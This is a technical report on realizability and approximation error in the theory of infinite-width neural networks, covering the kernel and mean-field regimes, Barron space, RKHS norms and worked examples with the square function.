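# Realizability and Approximation Error in the Theory of Infinite-Width Neural Networks

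## Wide networks and the three sources of error

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit data. The width of a network is the number of neurons in a layer. Much of the mathematical theory of deep learning concerns networks whose width grows without limit, because the formulas become simpler in that limit. Theorems about such networks need some assumption about the function to be learned. Realizability is the assumption that an infinitely wide network represents this function exactly, using weights with a finite norm. Theorists who want to assume less can let the function lie outside the class that these networks represent and bound the approximation error, which is the gap between the function and the closest network.

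### Regression and the two-layer network

We consider regression, where each data point consists of an input x, a list of d numbers, and a label y, a single number. If we predict house prices from floor area and age, for example, d is 2. The training data are n pairs drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and the predictor has to do well on future pairs drawn independently from the same distribution. The squared loss of a predictor f on one pair is (y − f(x))², and the risk R(f) is the average of this loss over the distribution.

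Under squared loss the best possible predictor is the average label for each input, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains. This function is the target, f*. Even f* has positive risk if the labels are noisy, so the interesting quantity is the excess over it:

R(f) − R(f*) = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²]

The identity holds because the noise averages to zero at every x, so the cross term vanishes when one expands the square. It turns a question about prediction into one about the distance between functions. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its treatment of regression on this identity.

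The simplest network worth studying has two layers:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Neuron i takes a weighted sum wᵢ·x of the inputs, adds an offset bᵢ, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by an output weight aᵢ. The network's output is the sum of these results over its m neurons, where m is the width. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which is zero up to a kink at z = 0 and rises in a straight line after it. With a single input, a ReLU network of width m therefore computes a continuous function made of straight segments, with at most m kinks.

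### Why theorists let the width go to infinity

A network with a million neurons has millions of interacting weights, too many to follow individually, so theorists study infinite networks instead. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares this approach to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which also describes a finite parcel of gas. The approach rests on a belief the paper calls the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous equation. The hypothesis has not yet been stated precisely or proved.

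There is more than one infinite width, however. Which limit appears depends on the factor in front of the sum.

Suppose the factor is 1/√m and the weights start at random values. A small change in one neuron then alters the output by 1/√m times that change. If each of the m neurons moves by about 1/√m in a useful direction, the effects add up to a change of order one, which is enough to fit the data. The wider the network, the less any neuron has to move, and the network stays close to its linear expansion around the initial weights θ₀:

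f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

In the kernel regime, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) serves as a fixed list of features of x, and learning reduces to linear regression on them. The inner product of these gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of similarity between the inputs that stays constant throughout training. How well the result generalizes depends on how well the kernel suits the task, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes in terms of alignment between the kernel's spectrum and the target.

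With the factor 1/m the arithmetic changes. A neuron's influence on the output is now of order 1/m, so the neurons have to travel a distance of order one before the output changes appreciably. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treat them as the particles of a gas and track only their density ρ. As m grows, the average over neurons becomes an integral:

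(1/m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) → ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dρ(a, w, b)

This is the mean-field regime. Training moves the density, so the features change, and the width no longer appears in the equation. The risk also becomes a convex function of ρ, although it is far from convex in the individual weights. Gradient descent can still fail to reach the minimum, as Mei and colleagues point out, because particles must move continuously, which rules out some changes to the density that would lower the risk.

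Width alone does not determine which regime a network is in. A 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces, shows both regimes in a finite network. A student network of width 200 learns to match a teacher network with three ReLU neurons on two-dimensional inputs. When the experimenters multiply the student's averaged output by 0.1, its weight vectors grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. When they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still falls.

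The factor in front does not affect what a finite network can represent, since the output weights can absorb it. Wojtowytsch and E (2020) note in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that the two scalings are equivalent for approximation but behave entirely differently under training. The difference in training can be large. Parities, for example, are functions that indicate whether the number of −1s among certain ±1 inputs is odd or even. Small networks can compute them, but kernel methods provably need more samples than any polynomial in d to learn them, as Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) recall in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*.

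Vaintrob and Hänni's own theorem addresses a different worry, that infinitely many neurons might let a network learn things no real network can. They prove that, for Bayesian networks of fixed depth at the mean-field scaling, with inputs of ±1, the targets learnable from polynomially many samples at infinite width are the same as those learnable at polynomial width. This supports using the infinite-width limit as an idealization. However, the theorem concerns a learner that conditions random weights on the data, and it does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the same solution.

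### Approximation, estimation and optimization

Fix a class of functions, for instance all networks of width m. Let f₁ be the function in the class with the lowest risk, f₂ the one that fits the n training pairs best, and f₃ the one that the training algorithm actually delivers. The excess risk of the delivered function splits into three parts:

R(f₃) − R(f*) = [R(f₁) − R(f*)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)]

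The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Statisticians had long worked with the first two. Bottou and Bousquet added the third in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), arguing that when data is plentiful and computing time is limited, it is better to stop the minimization early and process more examples. Some later work measures the optimization error on the training data rather than on the whole distribution. Jiao and colleagues do this, and their decomposition is an upper bound rather than an equality.

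More samples reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error, and more computing time reduces only the optimization error. A larger class lowers the approximation error, but the estimation error tends to rise because the class contains more functions that fit the sample and generalize poorly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls this the approximation-complexity trade-off. For very wide networks, the number of parameters is a poor measure of class size, since bounds based on it become vacuous once there are many more parameters than samples. Theorists therefore limit the total size of the weights instead of the number of neurons, which makes even an infinitely wide class usable.

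A target is realizable if it belongs to the class. Then f₁ = f*, and the approximation error is zero. The other two errors remain because the learner has to find the target from finitely many samples, with an algorithm that may get stuck. If the target lies outside the class, the problem is misspecified, and the total error cannot fall below the approximation error. Realizability and misspecification depend on both the target and the class, so the same target can be realizable for one class and misspecified for another.

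Few theorists regard realizability as a description of real data. Bottou and Bousquet introduce the approximation error precisely because the optimal function "is unlikely to belong" to the chosen family, and Zhao calls the assumption "a clean mathematical starting point". The assumption is attractive because it allows stronger conclusions. For a class with p parameters, the elementary bound on the estimation error is of order √(p/n). If some function in the class fits every training pair without error, Bottou and Bousquet show that the bound improves to order (p/n) log(n/p). With p = 10 and n = 100,000, and ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.01 to about 0.0009. Squared loss can give similarly fast rates without realizability, but those bounds still include the approximation error as a separate term.

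### A worked example: the square function

The function f*(x) = x², with x uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, is a simple enough example to compute by hand. Many of the approximation rates for deep networks that Jiao and colleagues review rely on Yarotsky's sawtooth construction for x².

Start with the class of straight lines. By symmetry the best line is flat, at the average height of the target, which is 1/3. The mean squared error it leaves is the variance of x²:

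E[x⁴] − (E[x²])² = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089

When we fit a line by least squares to n samples whose labels have noise of variance s², a standard calculation gives an estimation error of about (8/35 + 2s²)/n for large n. With a thousand noiseless samples, this is about 0.0002, roughly four hundred times smaller than the approximation error of 4/45, which more samples would not reduce. The term 8/35 remains when s is zero because the part of the target that a line cannot fit acts like additional noise. If the target were a line, two noiseless samples would be enough to determine it.

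The next approximation is a function made of m straight pieces of equal width, joined end to end, each with both ends on the parabola. Each piece has width 2/m, and the gap is widest at its middle, where it equals the square of half that width, so the maximum error is 1/m². A ReLU network produces this function with m + 1 neurons: one for the constant, one for the initial slope, and one for each of the m − 1 kinks. With ten pieces, the maximum error is 0.01.

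The mean squared error is lower if the joints do not have to lie on the parabola. On an interval of half-length k, the best line has a mean squared error of 4k⁴/45, by the same calculation as before. Pieces of equal length give the smallest total error, and the best lines on neighbouring pieces meet at the joints, so a ReLU network can produce them. The smallest mean squared error with m pieces is therefore 4/(45m⁴), or about 0.000009 for ten pieces. This error falls quickly as m grows but never reaches zero, because a network with finitely many ReLU neurons consists of finitely many straight segments and no part of a parabola is straight.

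At infinite width the situation changes. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, shows that any differentiable function on an interval, once shifted to start at zero, is an integral over step functions, with the derivative as the weight of each step. Integrating once more replaces steps by ReLUs and the first derivative by the second. For the square, whose value at −1 is 1, whose slope there is −2 and whose second derivative is 2 everywhere, the formula reads:

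x² = 1 − 2(x + 1) + ∫ 2·max(0, x − b) db, with b running from −1 to 1

The integrand is zero when b exceeds x, so the integral equals (x + 1)², and the formula gives 1 − 2(x + 1) + (x + 1)² = ((x + 1) − 1)² = x². Every term is made of ReLU neurons. The constant 1 is a neuron whose output does not depend on its input, x + 1 equals max(0, x + 1) on this interval, and the integral is a continuum of neurons with one kink at each point b. The absolute values of their output weights have a finite sum, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The chain of m pieces that touches the parabola is a coarse version of the same formula, with m − 1 kinks of weight 4/m in place of the continuum.

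No ReLU network of finite width computes x² exactly, but the infinite-width class contains it. Realizability in the infinite-width sense is therefore a much weaker assumption than that some network of practical size computes the target exactly.

### Membership and closeness

Even at infinite width, some reasonable targets are not realizable. Universal approximation theorems establish that wide enough networks come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded closed region, but not that any network equals the function. The finite networks in the example approach x² arbitrarily well, yet none of them equals it. Similarly, a continuous function may be a limit of infinitely wide networks whose total weight has to grow without bound as the error shrinks. Wojtowytsch and E give an example in many dimensions, a function built from the largest coordinate of the input. It never changes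 abruptly, yet no infinitely wide ReLU network with finite total weight represents it. For such a target, the approximation error can be made as small as desired by allowing more weight, but it stays above zero under any finite limit on the weight.

Whether this distinction matters depends on what one wants to prove. If the target belongs to the infinite-width class with finite representation cost κ, one can ask how many samples n, how many neurons m and how much training time t suffice for an error of ε, and whether these numbers stay manageable as the input dimension d grows. If the target is only continuous, or has a known number of derivatives, one can ask which of those guarantees still hold and how much weaker they become.

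## The functions an infinitely wide network can represent

Theorists use two main classes of infinitely wide networks. In both, a function is an average over infinitely many neurons, and its norm measures the size of the weights needed to produce it. One class keeps the distribution of the hidden weights (w, b) fixed, and the other lets it adapt to the target. Below, σ is the ReLU unless stated otherwise, |w|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, and every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

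### Fixed features

Draw the hidden weights from a set distribution π₀ and leave them alone. Only the output weights adapt to the target, which gives functions of the form

f(x) = E[a(w, b) σ(w·x + b)], with (w, b) drawn from π₀

Here a assigns an output weight to every hidden neuron, and its mean square E[a²] must be finite. Several choices of a can produce the same f, so the norm of f uses the smallest:

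‖f‖² = min E[a(w, b)²], over all a that produce f

With this norm the class is an RKHS. That means it has an inner product and a kernel k such that the inner product of f with k(·, x′) equals f(x′). The kernel can be read off from the formula for f. The value f(x′) is the average of a(w, b) times σ(w·x′ + b), which is an inner product between two sets of output weights. The function we need therefore has output weights σ(w·x′ + b), and its value at x is

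k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)]

We still need to check that no smaller weights produce this function. The smallest weights are the ones orthogonal to every choice of weights n that produces the zero function. The weights σ(w·x′ + b) satisfy this condition because E[n(w, b) σ(w·x′ + b)] is the value at x′ of the function that n produces, which is zero.

The kernel is large when two inputs activate the same neurons. Suppose b = 0 and w is equally likely to point in any direction. For two inputs of length one at an angle φ, the kernel is then proportional to ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)/π. In *Kolmogorov width decay and poor approximators in machine learning*, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) take this formula from earlier work. The formula equals 1 for identical inputs, about 0.32 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones, which never activate the same neuron.

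In the kernel regime, the features also include derivatives with respect to the hidden weights. The derivative of a neuron aσ(w·x + b) with respect to a is σ(w·x + b). With respect to w it is aσ′(w·x + b)x, and with respect to b it is aσ′(w·x + b), where σ′ is the step function that jumps from 0 to 1. Multiplying these derivatives at two inputs and averaging over the initial weights gives the NTK:

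k_NTK(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)] + (x·x′ + 1) E[a² σ′(w·x + b) σ′(w·x′ + b)]

The first term is the kernel for fixed hidden weights. The gradient term is also a valid kernel, because it is an average of products of features. Adding a kernel never removes functions, so the NTK class contains every function in the fixed-weight class, and each function's NTK norm is no larger than its fixed-weight norm.

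The NTK class can be strictly larger than the fixed-weight class. Suppose the network has one input x between 0 and 1, and at initialization w = 1, a = ±1, and b is uniform between −1 and 0. The fixed-weight features are then ReLUs with kinks at t = −b, while the derivatives with respect to b are steps at t. A mixture of steps with heights c(t) gives the function ∫ c(t) dt from 0 to x, where c can be any function with a finite mean square. Choosing c(t) = t^(−1/4) gives f(x) = (4/3)x^(3/4), which has infinite slope at zero. Mixtures of the ReLUs have bounded slope, so none of them can equal f.

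This example conflicts with a claim by E and Wojtowytsch that, for bounded weights, the NTK is at most a constant times the fixed-weight kernel, which would make the two classes equal. Their derivation bounds the length of a vector from above by the length of its projection onto a unit vector, but the projection can be shorter than the vector. Their inequality in the other direction is sound and gives the inclusion.

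### Learned features and the Barron norm

Now let the distribution of the hidden weights vary as well. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, study all functions of the form

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dρ(a, w, b)

where ρ can be any probability distribution over neurons. They define the Barron norm as

‖f‖_B = inf E_ρ[|a| (|w|₁ + |b|)]

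with the infimum, or greatest lower bound, over all ρ that represent f. Barron space is the set of functions for which this number is finite. The cost of a neuron is a product because a ReLU neuron stays the same if one doubles w and b and halves a. The product stays the same too, so nobody can lower the cost by shifting weight from one layer to the other.

The infimum is necessary because many distributions can represent the same function with different values of the quantity being minimized. E and Wojtowytsch (2020) give several examples in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*. If every neuron is paired with a copy that has the opposite output weight, the network computes zero but this quantity is positive. Common random initializations have this symmetry. The function x₁² + x₂² on a disk can be represented by neurons that point along the two coordinate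 axes, along any rotated pair of axes, or evenly in all directions.

The square function on the interval from −1 to 1 shows how much the choice can matter. The formula in the introduction had a total output weight of 7. If we count the hidden weights as well, its constant costs 1, its linear term costs 2·(1 + 1) = 4 and its continuum of kinks costs ∫ 2(1 + |b|) db = 6, so the total is 11. A cheaper formula uses neurons that are active only on the side away from zero:

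x² = ∫ 2σ(x − t) dt + ∫ 2σ(−x − t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1 in both integrals

Each integral contributes 3, so the total is 6. No representation has a smaller total. The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so the slope must change at rate 2 at every point t, and each unit of change at t adds at least 1 + |t|. Integrating 2(1 + |t|) over the interval gives 6, so the Barron norm of x² is exactly 6.

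The norm also bounds how steep the function can be. A ReLU never changes faster than its argument, so for any representation

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ E_ρ[|a| |w·(x − y)|] ≤ E_ρ[|a| |w|₁] · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Taking the infimum over representations shows that f is Lipschitz with constant at most ‖f‖_B. The bound holds when distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, and therefore also for Euclidean distance. It can be loose. The square function has slope at most 2 on this interval, but its Barron norm is 6. The converse is false because many Lipschitz functions have infinite Barron norm.

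E and colleagues also connect the Barron norm to finite networks. The path norm of a network of width m is the average of |aᵢ|(|wᵢ|₁ + |bᵢ|) over its neurons. If networks with path norms below Q converge at every point to a continuous function, that function lies in Barron space and has Barron norm at most Q. Conversely, every Barron function is a mean-square limit of finite networks whose path norms are at most twice its Barron norm.

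### How the two classes compare

Every function in the RKHS for fixed hidden weights is a Barron function. If output weights a produce f with hidden weights from π₀, then

‖f‖_B ≤ E[|a| (|w|₁ + |b|)] ≤ √E[a²] · √E[(|w|₁ + |b|)²]

The first inequality holds because the infimum includes this representation, and the second is Cauchy–Schwarz. If we scale the hidden weights so that |w|₁ + |b| = 1, the last factor is 1, and choosing the smallest a gives ‖f‖_B ≤ ‖f‖.

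The reverse inclusion fails even for a single neuron. Its Barron norm is at most |w|₁ + |b|, because ρ can put all its probability on that neuron. A smooth π₀ gives zero probability to any particular neuron, so the fixed-weight model must approximate it with a cluster of similar ones. If the cluster has probability p, its output weights must be about 1/p. Their mean absolute value is then about 1, but their mean square is about 1/p, so the norm is about 1/√p. This is 1,000 when p is 0.000001, and it diverges as the cluster shrinks to the exact neuron. The problem is worse in high dimension, because the probability π₀ gives to neurons within a distance δ of a given one falls roughly like δ^d. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) uses single neurons to illustrate that the fixed-weight space is too small to adapt to the structure of a target.

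The relation between the classes becomes exact if π₀ can be chosen after seeing the target. E and colleagues prove that Barron space is the union of the RKHSs for all possible distributions of hidden weights. Take a representation in which |a|(|w|₁ + |b|) averages Q, where a is a neuron's output weight. Scale each neuron so that |w|₁ + |b| = 1, and draw the neurons with probability proportional to this product. Every output weight is then Q or −Q, so their mean square is Q². For the square function, this means placing the kinks with density (1 + |t|)/3, and every output weight is 6. Every target in Barron space therefore lies in the RKHS of some kernel, but different targets need different kernels, and a kernel method has to fix its kernel before training. Because the rescaling makes the product the same for every neuron, the Barron norm does not change if the average in its definition is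 replaced by the root mean square or the maximum.

The proof of inclusion does not extend to the NTK. The function (4/3)x^(3/4) belongs to the NTK class in the example above but is not Lipschitz, so it cannot be a Barron function. The step functions in the NTK are limits of ReLU difference quotients, [σ(x − t + h) − σ(x − t)]/h, whose output weights of size 1/h grow without bound as h shrinks. In a real network at the NTK scaling, the contributions of many random neurons nearly cancel, and small changes in their weights disturb the cancellation. Networks trained in the kernel regime can therefore represent some functions that Barron space excludes, even though Barron space contains all single neurons and the NTK class in general does not.

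### Barron's Fourier condition

The infimum over distributions is usually hard to compute, so it helps to have a test that works on the function itself. Barron gave one in 1993 for networks with sigmoidal activations, which level off at two fixed values. It uses the Fourier transform f̂(ξ), which describes how strongly a wave of frequency ξ contributes to f, and requires

∫ |ξ| |f̂(ξ)| dξ < ∞

For ReLU networks the corresponding condition has the square of the frequency. If f is continuous on the unit cube, let γ(f) be the smallest value of ∫ |ξ|₁² |f̂(ξ)| dξ over all extensions of f to the whole space. E and colleagues restate a later theorem that gives

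‖f‖_B ≤ 2γ(f) + 2|∇f(0)|₁ + 2|f(0)|

The square arises for the same reason that second derivatives appear in the formula for x². A wave cos(ξ·x) varies in only one direction, and its second derivative in that direction is of order |ξ|². The norm of a ReLU representation grows with the total change in slope, so the wave's norm is about |ξ|². The Fourier transform writes f as a mixture of waves, and the norm of f is at most the sum of theirs.

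The bell curve f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) in d dimensions has the standard normal density as its Fourier transform. So γ(f) is at most the average of |ξ|₁² when ξ has d independent standard normal coordinates, which is d + 2d(d − 1)/π. Since f(0) = 1 and the gradient at zero vanishes, the Barron norm is at most 2d + 4d(d − 1)/π + 2. This bound is about 137 in ten dimensions and grows only like d².

Failing the test does not exclude a function from Barron space. E and Wojtowytsch point out that any function with a finite Fourier cost is continuously differentiable, whereas a finite ReLU network that is not linear has kinks. Their example is the tent function, max(1 − |x|, 0), which three neurons represent exactly:

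max(1 − |x|, 0) = σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1)

These weights give a Barron norm of at most 6, but f̂(ξ) falls off only like 1/ξ², so the integral of ξ²|f̂(ξ)| diverges. Unlike the Barron norm, this integral does not depend on the activation function. The usual guarantee that the integral is finite requires f to have more than d/2 + 2 square-integrable derivatives, a number that increases with the dimension d.

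### Names for the same and different spaces

*Space-Time Approximation with Shallow Neural Networks in Fourier Lebesgue spaces* (2023) notes that "Barron space" has two meanings in the literature. Some authors use it for the functions that satisfy a Fourier condition, more precisely called the spectral Barron space. Others use it for the infinite-width class of E, Ma and Wu, as this report does. Liao and Ming (2023), in *Spectral Barron space for deep neural network approximation*, cite claims that the spectral space is considerably smaller. The spectral space with squared frequencies is strictly smaller than the ReLU Barron space, as the tent function shows.

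The infinite-width class has several names. Bach calls it F₁ and writes F₂ for the RKHS with fixed hidden weights. Instead of a probability distribution over neurons, Bach uses a signed measure, which assigns positive or negative output weight to each region of hidden weights. The variation norm of f is the smallest total mass, ignoring signs, among the measures that produce f, and the functions with finite variation norm form the variation space. *Approximation power of random neural networks* (Bailey, Ji et al., 2019) also uses the total mass of a signed measure as the complexity of an infinitely wide ReLU network. For ReLU networks with hidden weights of unit size, F₁ and Barron space are the same space, with equal norms.

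Another description uses the function's averages over hyperplanes in the input space and leads to the Radon-BV space. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this space, like the variation space, contains the spectral space with squared frequencies. Representation cost is the general term for the minimum weight size over all networks that produce a given function.

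### Beyond ReLU

The definition by E, Ma and Wu remains in use for ReLU networks; *Deep lifts* (2026), for example, adopts it unchanged. The plain weight penalty does not work for other activations. A sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 equals 1/2 at zero, so a neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 outputs a nonzero constant with zero penalty. Every constant function would then have norm zero, but only the zero function can have norm zero.

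A simple repair is to charge |a|(|w|₁ + |b| + 1) for each neuron, as E and colleagues do. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On generalized Barron spaces for shallow neural networks*, let the charge be any positive, non-decreasing function φ that grows at least as fast as the activation:

‖f‖ = inf ∫ φ(|w|₁ + |b|) d|ρ|(w, b)

Here ρ is a signed measure representing the output weights, and |ρ| is the same measure with the signs removed. Taking φ(u) = 1 + u with ReLU activation gives ordinary Barron space, with norms that agree up to a factor of 2. Taking φ(u) = (1 + u)^s with a complex exponential as the activation gives the spectral Barron space of order s.

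For ReLU networks the choice of φ hardly matters, and even an exponential φ leaves the space unchanged. One can always rescale a ReLU neuron to unit size, so large arguments of φ never come into play. With a sine activation there is no such escape, because the size of w sets the frequency. Lu and Zhang illustrate this with φ(u) = 1 + u and the function

f(x) = Σ sin(13ⁱπx)/(26ⁱπ), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

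The norm is finite, and f has a continuous derivative, but that derivative is a Weierstrass function, which is not differentiable at any point. A smooth activation thus does not guarantee smooth functions at infinite width. Lu and Zhang prove that a faster-growing φ bounds more of the function's derivatives, provided the activation is smooth enough. Realizability for a sine network therefore depends on the penalty on large hidden weights as well as on the activation.

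### Deep networks

With one hidden layer, the output is an average over neurons, and only the distribution of those neurons can vary for a given target function. In a deep network, the functions computed by the intermediate layers can vary too, because the target fixes only the last layer's output. For example, to compute x⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1, a network can square its input twice, or it can pass x unchanged through the first stage and compute the fourth power in the next.

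The two ways of computing x⁴ also differ in representation cost. By the same calculation as for x², squaring twice has a cost of 6 for the first stage and 3 for the second, whose input lies between 0 and 1. Passing x along first, as σ(x) − σ(−x), has a cost of 2, and computing the fourth power in the next stage then has a cost of 14. A definition of the cost of x⁴ must combine the costs of the stages and minimize over all the functions the inner layers could compute. *Deep lifts* replaces width with depth by converting a shallow network with r neurons on p inputs into one of depth r and width 2p + 3, which carries the input along and adds one neuron's contribution per layer.

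Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, reviews several proposed norms for deep networks, with definitions based on tree-shaped networks, residual networks of infinite depth, compositions of Radon-BV functions and sequences of RKHSs. Welper's own proposal starts from the error caused by replacing an infinite layer with a finite sample of its neurons.

Fix what every layer of the infinite network computes. For layer l, draw a random neuron and compare its contribution with the layer's average. Measure the squared deviation using the second derivative of the loss with respect to that layer, so that deviations count more when the later layers amplify them. The layer Barron smoothness B_l² is the smallest possible average of this quantity over all distributions of neurons that leave the layers' outputs unchanged. If layer l has width m_l, Welper proves that the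 lowest expected loss of a sampled network is

min Σ B_l²/(2m_l), plus a remainder of order 1/m²

where m is the smallest width and the minimum runs over all infinite networks with zero loss. The theorem assumes bounded weights and layers with several bounded derivatives, which rules out a direct application to ReLU networks. The framework does cover skip connections and attention layers.

For one hidden layer and squared loss, the first term reduces to the variance of a single neuron's contribution, divided by m, and here the formula is also exact for ReLU networks. This variance can be much smaller than the squared Barron norm that usually appears in its place. For the square function with uniform inputs, the best distribution of neurons gives a variance of 17/75, or about 0.23, while the squared Barron norm is 36.

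Welper describes the best inner layers as "highly non-unique" and leaves open how to find them. The layer smoothness can therefore measure a particular infinite network, but finding the corresponding value for a target function still requires searching over all the ways to divide the computation among the layers.

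## What it means for a target to be realizable

A paper that assumes a realizable target can mean any of six things:

1. A network of finite width equals the target. In teacher–student experiments, for example, one network produces the labels and another learns from them.
2. The target belongs to the infinite-width class, with some finite norm. This is the default meaning below.
3. The target belongs to the class, and its norm is at most a known number κ.
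4. Members of the class come arbitrarily close to the target, which need not be a member itself.
5. Some member of the class agrees with the target on the training inputs.
6. The target is a random function, drawn from the distribution of the network's output at initialization.

Every two-layer ReLU network of finite width belongs to Barron space, but Barron space also contains functions that no such network represents exactly, such as the square function. *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains* (2025) associates two RKHSs with infinite width, one for fixed hidden weights and one for the NTK, and some very small networks lie outside both.

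### Norm bounds and limits

Membership in the class only means that the target's norm is finite. A theorem that bounds the number of samples needed also requires a bound κ on the norm, because the class contains every multiple of each of its members and so has no largest norm. For one function in a fixed dimension, the norm affects only a constant in the sample bound. For a family of targets, one for each input dimension d, the norm can grow exponentially with d while every target stays in its class. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) therefore assumes that the target lies in a ball inside the NTK's RKHS. It uses separate bounds for the output, hidden and attention weights, combines them into one radius, and uses that radius to measure the difficulty of the regression problem.

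Every continuous function is a limit of wide networks by universal approximation, so almost any target is realizable if limits count. Whether a limit can fall outside the class depends on how distance is measured. E and Wojtowytsch prove that Barron space is complete in its own norm, so a sequence of Barron functions that is Cauchy in that norm converges to a Barron function. The limit can lie outside the space only if the sequence converges in a weaker sense, such as mean squared error.

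For a target outside the space, no function in the class minimizes the risk. Wojtowytsch and E compare training on such a target to minimizing F(x) = x^(−α), which approaches zero as x grows but never reaches it. Under continuous-time gradient descent, F decreases like t^(−α/(α+2)). With α = 0.1, the elapsed time must grow by a factor of 2²¹, or about two million, to halve F, even though F is smooth, convex and one-dimensional.

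### Matching the training sample

Take n training inputs with labels y, and let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Suppose K is positive definite, which means that cᵀKc > 0 for every nonzero list of numbers c. Then K has an inverse, and we can define

f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with c = K⁻¹y

The values of f at the training inputs are Kc = y, so f matches every label. Its squared norm is cᵀKc = yᵀK⁻¹y. Any other function in the RKHS that matches the labels has the form f + h, where h is zero at all the training inputs. The inner product of h with k(·, xᵢ) equals h(xᵢ) = 0, so h is orthogonal to f, and adding it cannot reduce the norm.

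A positive definite K therefore guarantees a match for any labels, including pure noise, and the minimum squared norm of a match is yᵀK⁻¹y. For learned features, Bach shows similarly that if only the values at n inputs matter, the best function under a given limit on the variation norm needs at most n neurons. So on a finite sample, a finite network can match any labels that an infinite-width network can.

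The norm is what distinguishes a good target from noise. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1, whose hidden neurons are steps from 0 to 1 at uniformly random positions. Two inputs x and x′ both lie beyond a step with probability min(x, x′), so this is the kernel. For inputs at 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, inverting K gives

yᵀK⁻¹y = n[y₁² + (y₂ − y₁)² + … + (yₙ − yₙ₋₁)²]

If the target is f*(x) = x, every difference is 1/n and the total is 1 for any n. If the labels are random signs, the average total is 2n² − n, which is about two million for a thousand samples. The network fits the data exactly in both cases.

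If f* belongs to the RKHS, yᵀK⁻¹y is at most ‖f*‖², because f* is one of the functions that match the labels. Conversely, if yᵀK⁻¹y stays below a fixed bound for every finite set of inputs, f* belongs to the RKHS. Because membership depends on all finite sets of inputs, no single training set can confirm it.

### Functions drawn from the prior

At initialization, the output of a network scaled by 1/√m is a sum of many small independent terms. As the width m grows, the output approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any n inputs have a joint normal distribution. If the output weights have mean zero and variance one, the covariance matrix of these values is K, the matrix of the kernel with fixed hidden weights. Bayesian work uses this distribution as the prior, and it seems natural to assume the target is a draw from it.

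Such a draw almost never belongs to the RKHS of the same kernel. If its values y at n inputs have covariance K, then yᵀK⁻¹y is distributed as the sum of squares of n independent standard normal variables. This sum has mean n and, provided K stays invertible, increases without bound with probability one as n grows. For a function f in the RKHS, the same quantity is at most ‖f‖². In the example with random steps, the draws are paths of Brownian motion, which have no derivative anywhere, while every member of the RKHS has a square-integrable derivative.

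Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, reach the same conclusion through a zero-one law. If an RKHS contains the RKHS of a Gaussian process's kernel, a draw from the process lies in the first RKHS with probability zero or one. For the kernel's own RKHS, the probability is zero if that space is infinite-dimensional. A somewhat larger RKHS can contain the draws. In one of their examples, functions in the kernel's RKHS have two square-integrable derivatives, while the draws have just under one and a half. With d inputs, the draws have about d/2 fewer derivatives than functions in the kernel's RKHS.

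A theorem that assumes the target is in the RKHS therefore does not cover targets drawn from the prior. Kernel methods can still suit these targets, which are misspecified but well approximated by functions in the RKHS. The posterior mean under this prior equals the output of kernel ridge regression, which fits the data with a penalty on the squared RKHS norm. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, with the right penalty, kernel ridge regression converges at the best possible rate for targets as smooth as the draws.

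### A single neuron in the kernel regime

The single ReLU neuron σ(w·x) is the simplest teacher. Bach observed that it generally lies outside the fixed-weight RKHS, and this can be made precise when the inputs have length one and the hidden weights point in uniformly random directions. Functions on the sphere are sums of spherical harmonics, which are waves like the sines and cosines on a circle. The kernel averages products of neurons, so its weight on each harmonic is the average squared amplitude of a neuron in that harmonic. The squared RKHS norm divides a function's squared amplitudes by these weights and sums the results. By symmetry, the terms for a single neuron average exactly 1 per harmonic. A neuron has nonzero amplitude in infinitely many harmonics, so its norm is infinite in every dimension of two or more. Kanagawa and colleagues find the same growth for a draw from the prior,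 whose first m terms have an average squared norm of m.

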